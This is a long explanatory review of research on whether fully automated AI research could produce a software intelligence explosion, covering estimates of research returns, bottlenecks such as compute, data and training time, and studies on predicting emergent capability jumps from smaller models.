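Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. For progress to become ten times faster, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

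In an example with r = 0.7, Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation has already cut the time for the first doubling to one month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before. The table continues both examples to nine doublings.

| Doubling | r = 1.39: months taken | Total | r = 0.7: months taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
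| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 28.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 10.8 | 39.0 |

With r at 0.7, software quality doubles about five and a half times in the first year but only about twice in the second. This slowing process still stays ahead of the accelerating one for the first six doublings because it starts much faster. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that it would improve AI in its first year about as much as software, better chips and higher spending combined now do in a year. So even with r below 1, AI could still improve quickly in the first year after full automation.

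In the accelerating case, nine doublings take 17 months. At the old pace they would have taken about 40 months, so progress over the whole period is about 2.4 times as fast as before. Most of the acceleration comes late, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would be over by about month 19, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down in this limit, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast.

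Ord shows that the infinity also depends on the form of the equation. In the standard model, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, so if progress accelerates at all, software quality becomes infinite by a finite date. If each doubling instead adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, successive doublings might take about a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The sum of those times has no upper limit, so software quality never becomes infinite, although it still grows faster than any exponential. Historical data can't settle which form is right for an intelligence explosion, because economists have tested the standard model mostly on growth of a few per cent a year.

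### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation because human research effort has been growing too. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth equation requires E^λ and A^β to grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r was about 4. They advise readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

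For AI, they rely most on work by the research group Epoch AI on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. For three subfields of AI, they compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing research papers, and fitted the growth equation to the results. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, r is about 1.9, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is about 1.3, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is wider, from 0.38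 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The newest estimate, published by Tadepalli in October 2026, is closer to the threshold. He estimates that each year recently, AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both measured in doublings per year, gives 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a time when people still did most of the research.

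We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but not either number separately. This matters for the 17-month example, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β falls in proportion, r stays the same, but progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. If λ is 0.6, it takes about 37 months. So even if we knew r exactly, the date would still be uncertain by a year or two.

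### Why the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem is that the computing power available to AI developers grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from having more chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. In a software feedback loop the stock of chips hardly grows, so r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

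Tadepalli cites an experiment that shows how large this effect could be. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs of AI models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale supplied a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for all the others. Dividing that growth by Tadepalli's figure for staff gives an r of about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since a company that stopped buying chips today would still have a huge number and could keep finding ideas that work at that scale. But it shows why an r estimated during a building boom may not apply after the boom ends.

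The measures of research labour are also poor. Ho and Whitfill count people who publish in a field, but language models have also benefited from ideas in computer vision, and the count may miss the researchers who produced them. Leaving people out does not affect the estimate of r if their number grows at the same rate as everyone else's. But if the number of authors in a field grows by 40 per cent a year while the wider group that contributes to it grows by 20 per cent, counting the wider group would raise r by about 85 per cent. Including irrelevant people can also distort r if their number grows faster or slower than the rest.

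Another problem is that most estimates of r for AI measure how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing it takes to run the model. Nobody knows whether research effort reduces the two equally. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to the computing needed to run models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. He takes the figure from another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who inferred from the prices of freely downloadable models that this computing fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year, leaving aside better hardware. This measure is closer to the right quantity, but the figure comes from a few models over a short period that only partly overlaps with his staffing data.

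Other omissions may instead make estimates of the returns to research too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better scaffolding. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If he is right, gains in capability could increase effective research effort by more than the standard model allows.

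Eth and Davidson think improvements of both kinds matter a lot, and guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. They lower this guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays constant, partly because experiments need computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this limit in detail. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all AI research, unless people act to prevent it. That seems a fair reading of the evidence if "decently likely" means roughly even odds.

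### A simulation of the first year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a simulation to estimate how much progress would happen before it slows down, which is a separate question from whether progress accelerates. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the number of chips then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

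Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, with chips held constant | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at recent rates, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

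Their median for r shows how much such numbers depend on judgement. They started with Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which to find new ideas. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. They chose the initial factor of 2 because small machine-learning experiments had suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity had suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7, the same later adjustments would have given an r of about 1.0.

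The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They think the best possible software could learn between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficiently than a person. In the simulation, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

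In 57 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years did. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden round their results to 60 and 20 per cent and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

The 60 per cent figure depends less on r than it may appear. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress and chips the other half, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60 per cent chance that it is at least sixfold. If the pace never changed after that, the result would therefore be almost the same. The chance of ten years' progress in one year would be 17 per cent,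 also close to the simulation's result. Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. Three years of progress happened within four months in 41 per cent of runs, but would have done so in about 21 per cent if the pace had stayed constant. The returns to research therefore matter most for the sudden scenarios, which would leave governments the least time to respond.

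The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers' guesses of how much such a workforce would accelerate overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave speed-ups in software progress of 10 to 28 times, and Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. They also note that earlier AI systems may have found the easy improvements by then. In a version of the simulation where AI takes over the work gradually, three years of progress in one year was still more likely than not.

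The growth equation alone cannot give this number. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. With λ at 1.40, a workforce only a thousand times larger than today's would make progress about 16,000 times faster, which nobody believes. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by starting from today's pace. Davidson and Houlden use a smaller λ and count experiments as a separate input, which gives a speed-up of about 15 times.

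### Data that would narrow r

Tadepalli calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, while learning all five of his other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion happened in none of the 20 per cent of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest 20 per cent.

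AI companies could supply much of the missing data. They know how much computing power each of their models needs to reach a fixed score, and how many people worked on reducing that amount. A record of both over several years would give a direct measure of how efficiently models run at the companies where an explosion would start. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Those figures would help separate the contribution of people from that of chips.

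Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, write in a research note (METR, 2026) that the least certain relationship is how much a more capable model speeds up work on improving algorithms. Records of past spending cannot show how large this effect is, because models, staff and chips all improved together. A company could test it by giving similar research teams different models but the same computing budget, and comparing how much each team improved a standard training run. Varying the budget while keeping the model the same would show how much of the progress depends on chips.

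## What could hold the loop back

The simplest form of the growth equation has one input, research effort. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, people for tasks AI can't yet do, time for training runs to finish, and data to learn from. A shortage of any of these could stop the loop even if r is above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 test runs a month. If every idea needs its own test run, the company can test only 100 ideas a month, even with 10,000 researchers. Economists call inputs like these *complements*. But if a month of careful analysis by one researcher is as informative as one test run, researchers and test runs are *substitutes*. Growing from 100 to 10,000 researchers would then raise what the company learns each month from the equivalent of 200 test runs to 10,100, about 50 times as much.

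Most real cases fall between these extremes. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 when replacement is impossible. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows by what factor total research effort grows when a company gets more researchers but no more chips, assuming the two start with equal weight.

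| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can't raise research effort beyond a fixed limit. Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for a software-driven explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers could cause one without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

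To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at the mix of chips and staff that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek used for research from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily replace one input with the other buys much less of whichever becomes relatively expensive. They combined staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

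Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that staff made up a shrinking share of the cost. This is what happens when computation and staff are substitutes. On this reading, σ is 2.58 and an explosion looks possible.

However, the companies' largest training runs were growing too. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as those runs to be informative, its price went up. For example, if the largest run uses ten times as much computation as before and the price of computation halves, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet they took a growing share of the money, so the companies apparently could not replace them with people. This second calculation gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable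 from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace an experiment.

The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Better algorithms do not raise that number, because they make the experiments and the final training run more efficient in equal proportion. Whitfill and Wu's model does allow for smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the company can run a thousand times as many. But that is a one-off gain, and the number would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

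Chan and colleagues think this is plausible. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the methods. AI researchers could also look for approaches that use less computing power, or for improvements that need no experiments. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

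The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, with one unit for research to every three for training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI, in which about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Applying a fixed ratio also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of the second calculation, so its very close fit to the data is not much reassurance. The result of the first calculation depends heavily on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold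 of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

A company could learn more from controlled trials with its research teams, but Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a lot, experiments are the bottleneck.

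A shortage of chips could also hold back the loop by limiting the size of the final training run, since many past algorithmic innovations helped only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which, past a certain point, better algorithms don't help without more training compute. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning large runs. If so, a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing could direct its research towards algorithms that suit the chips it has.

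### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the tasks. If AI does them ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, 9 for AI's work and 10 for people's, so it finishes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days and finishes about 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, the 10 days of human work remain, so the project can't finish more than ten times as fast.

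This limit is less severe if AI keeps taking over more of the work. When people do only 5 per cent of it, the maximum gain is twentyfold, and at 1 per cent it is a hundredfold. Tadepalli's model represents this with μ (mu), the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when AI technology improves by 1 per cent. If μ is 1, every doubling of the technology halves the human share and so doubles the maximum gain. If μ is 0.5, every doubling raises the maximum by only about 41 per cent. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of software quality also halves the pace that a given effort can achieve. In the long run, progress then slows down unless the maximum gain at least doubles each time. Whether progress slows after AI has automated 90 per cent of research therefore depends on how fast the last 10 per cent disappears.

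*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy. In its model, progress or automation in one research sector, such as software or hardware, makes research in the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if this technological loop and the economic one are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

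To apply the condition, a modeller makes a table of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in every sector, including itself. Growth explodes if the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. Suppose 1 per cent better software speeds up software improvement by 0.5 per cent and hardware improvement by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent better hardware speeds up hardware improvement by 0.5 per cent and software improvement by 0.6 per cent. Neither sector would explode alone, because 0.5 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each starts to improve 1.1 per cent faster, so growth accelerates. If each sector's effect on the other were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the total would be 0.8 and growth would fade. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition in terms of money, requiring every dollar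 spent on running AI models to ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research, together with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. This is a weak forecast because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would constrain progress. The economic loop also depends on people letting companies build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

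The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, which would produce what they call "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, the run becomes only twice as efficient. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. A program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in the basic design of models, where checking takes many more resources.

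### Time

In the standard equation, progress is continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Real improvements arrive in rounds. Ord shows that this makes infinite growth much harder to achieve, and he illustrates the point with an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff from 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making chips faster, and the AI researchers themselves run on those chips. If they take two years to double the speed of the chips, they will then work twice as fast and can achieve the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, and so on:

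2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In this model, infinitely many doublings happen within four years because the generation time, the length of one trip round the loop, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it shrank more slowly, with rounds taking a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, AI could complete only finitely many rounds by any given date.

By Ord's theorem, AI capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The size of each gain hardly matters. If the generation times halve, as in Solomonoff's example, capability becomes infinite even if every round adds the same small amount. If the times don't shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are.

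In practice, rounds can't shrink to zero length. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first three take 24, 12 and 6 months, and every round after that takes 3. From then on, the speed doubles four times a year, or sixteenfold annually, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

Even if every generation takes the same time, capability can grow faster than any exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months, and its score on some capability scale is the square of the previous generation's. Starting from 2, the scores are 4, 16, 256 and, after a year, 65,536. A rival that starts from 2 and improves tenfold every three months is ahead for most of the year but ends it at 20,000. A rival that improved a thousandfold each time would stay ahead longer but would eventually fall behind, because once the first system's score passes 1,000,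 each squaring multiplies it by more than 1,000. The score is still finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into any period. Nobody knows whether AI could improve like this, but the example shows that a minimum generation time does not by itself prevent acceleration.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people set the pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth accelerates. When they can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. His result removes infinite growth from the forecast, but most of the danger remains. He notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

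The most important delay is probably the training run for a new leading model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion, but they suggest two ways around it. Developers could keep improving the same model after pretraining, or use more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. However, a company can't use the full efficiency gain both to shorten the run and to improve the model. If training becomes twice as efficient, it can halve a three-month run and get an equally good model, or keep the run at three months and get a better one.

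Delays also limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, much of the computation in a training run has to wait for earlier results. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner.

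Researchers also have to coordinate, which should be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies of a system can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results instantly. But they share biases too, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, after which the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If the tools keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

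Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small NanoGPT model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. The experiment would be cheap and would test an assumption that almost every model of an intelligence explosion relies on.

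### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the stock of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Mathematics and programming largely avoid this problem, because automatic checks let a model learn from its own attempts. Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.

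Biology is different because results often have to come from a living system. A computer running ten-second tests on a program can produce 8,640 results a day, while a laboratory bench running two-week experiments on cells produces 26 a year, and some of those will be wrong because of contamination or chance. More benches would help, but they cost money and need people or robots. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed in fields where no algorithm can score the output.

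Researchers disagree about how much the supply of data matters for the loop as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which would make data central to self-improvement. They also cite work by Epoch AI suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they already have, in which case data need not be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-off gain, and that developers could more easily expand the supply of data for later training, partly with AI's help.

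A shortage of data might change what an intelligence explosion produces more than whether one happens. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chalmers, separate the *narrow* capabilities that drive the loop from the *broad* ones that are useful in the wider economy. Work with checkable answers could therefore speed up while medicine or management improved much more slowly. But narrow progress might spread, for instance if an AI system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

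### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

All of these bottlenecks affect how much further AI progress an improvement in AI leads to, which Cunningham and colleagues try to measure directly. In their equations, a *self-sustaining acceleration* means the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with all outside inputs held fixed. This condition can hold for a while and then fail if a bottleneck starts to limit progress.

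To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many tests of AI. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is then:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r, except that research effort here includes computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency produces AI that roughly doubles research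 effort, just enough to achieve the next doubling in the same time.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 per cent figure, which would raise research effort only about 1.5 times for each doubling of efficiency. The true gain is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated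 the effect, and because making people four times as productive does not make research four times as fast if research also depends on chips.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. Using that figure would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so AI might already have passed it. Using another estimate they list, growth of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

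The 9 per cent gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. If the first ten of the 16 points made staff only 1.3 times as productive, and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six would have raised productivity by about 21 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

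## Experiments on predicting capability jumps

Estimates of how close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining itself use general scores, but an acceleration might start with one specific ability, such as choosing which experiments to run. Since 2022, researchers have run many experiments on how well developers can predict the next model's abilities by testing smaller and earlier models.

As developers train larger models on more data, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve called a *scaling law*. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves had held while computing power grew more than ten-millionfold. Specific abilities improved much less regularly as models grew.

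### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected results from several families of models, mostly using *few-shot prompting*, in which the model sees a few solved examples and then has to solve a new case.

The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right. The version with 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable connections in the network, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA family made a similar jump only at 68 billion parameters, after about five times as much training computation, so someone who had watched GPT-3 closely would have mispredicted when LaMDA would improve. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

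Experts can also misread why a model fails. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design, with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

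### Do harsh metrics create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Many tests give a point only if every token in the answer is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*^*L*. For an answer of ten tokens, that gives:

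| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising a model's accuracy per token from 50 to 80 per cent adds only 11 points to the whole-answer score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent adds 49. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will score zero on about nine in ten tests of 100 questions. These calculations assume that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but the curves calculated this way closely resemble the published ones.

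They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many examples. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on these tests appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

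This explains many of the jumps but does not make them harmless, since users usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its users see it go from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. The same would happen with an AI agent that has to get ten steps of an experiment right.

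Based on this argument, forecasters can extrapolate the smooth quantity and then convert it into the one people care about. However, the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 97 per cent accuracy per token and the true figure is 99, the predicted accuracy for a ten-token answer is 74 per cent instead of 90. For a hundred-token answer, it is 5 per cent instead of 37. Long research tasks involve many steps, so forecasts about them would be especially sensitive to small errors.

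Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned rising probability to the right answers while their scores were still close to chance. But this did not tell them when the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work on metrics had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

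### Jumps that remain under a gentler metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models scored at about chance until their loss fell to roughly 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure.

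The 28 smaller models, which ranged from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, all scored close to chance on those four tests. More models of the same kind would not have helped a forecaster, because none had reached the threshold.

Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same abilities, so once one model has crossed a threshold, a developer that keeps its training data the same can forecast the next model's loss and see whether it will cross that threshold too. But developers change their data all the time, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to the mixture used in that experiment. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work in which the match between loss and ability held when the architecture changed, but only if the pretraining data stayed the same.

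*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another obstacle to predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20 to 30 per cent, and that of a wrong option from 15 to 35 per cent. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at recognising the right answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change too.

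In the paper's data from a test of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions. The probability relative to the other options did so for only 40 per cent. Accuracy followed compute even less closely, and a score that gives partial credit for probability on the right option barely helped. This weakens the case for the remedy that Schaeffer had proposed a year earlier.

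*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reviewed data from two earlier projects and found that only 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. On the other tasks, some scores fell before they rose, some had no trend, and some jumped suddenly. Predictability also depends on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends comparing how well a benchmark separates good models from bad ones with how much its scores fluctuate at random, because this ratio helps to show whether results from small models will carry over to large ones.

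Some of the irregularity comes from careless experiments. Lourie and colleagues trained tiny models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and varied settings such as how fast they learn. They saw no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but an accurate one appeared when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so tuning them poorly can make a smooth trend look like noise. Even with good tuning, the researchers found that small errors build up when extending the curve far beyond the data.

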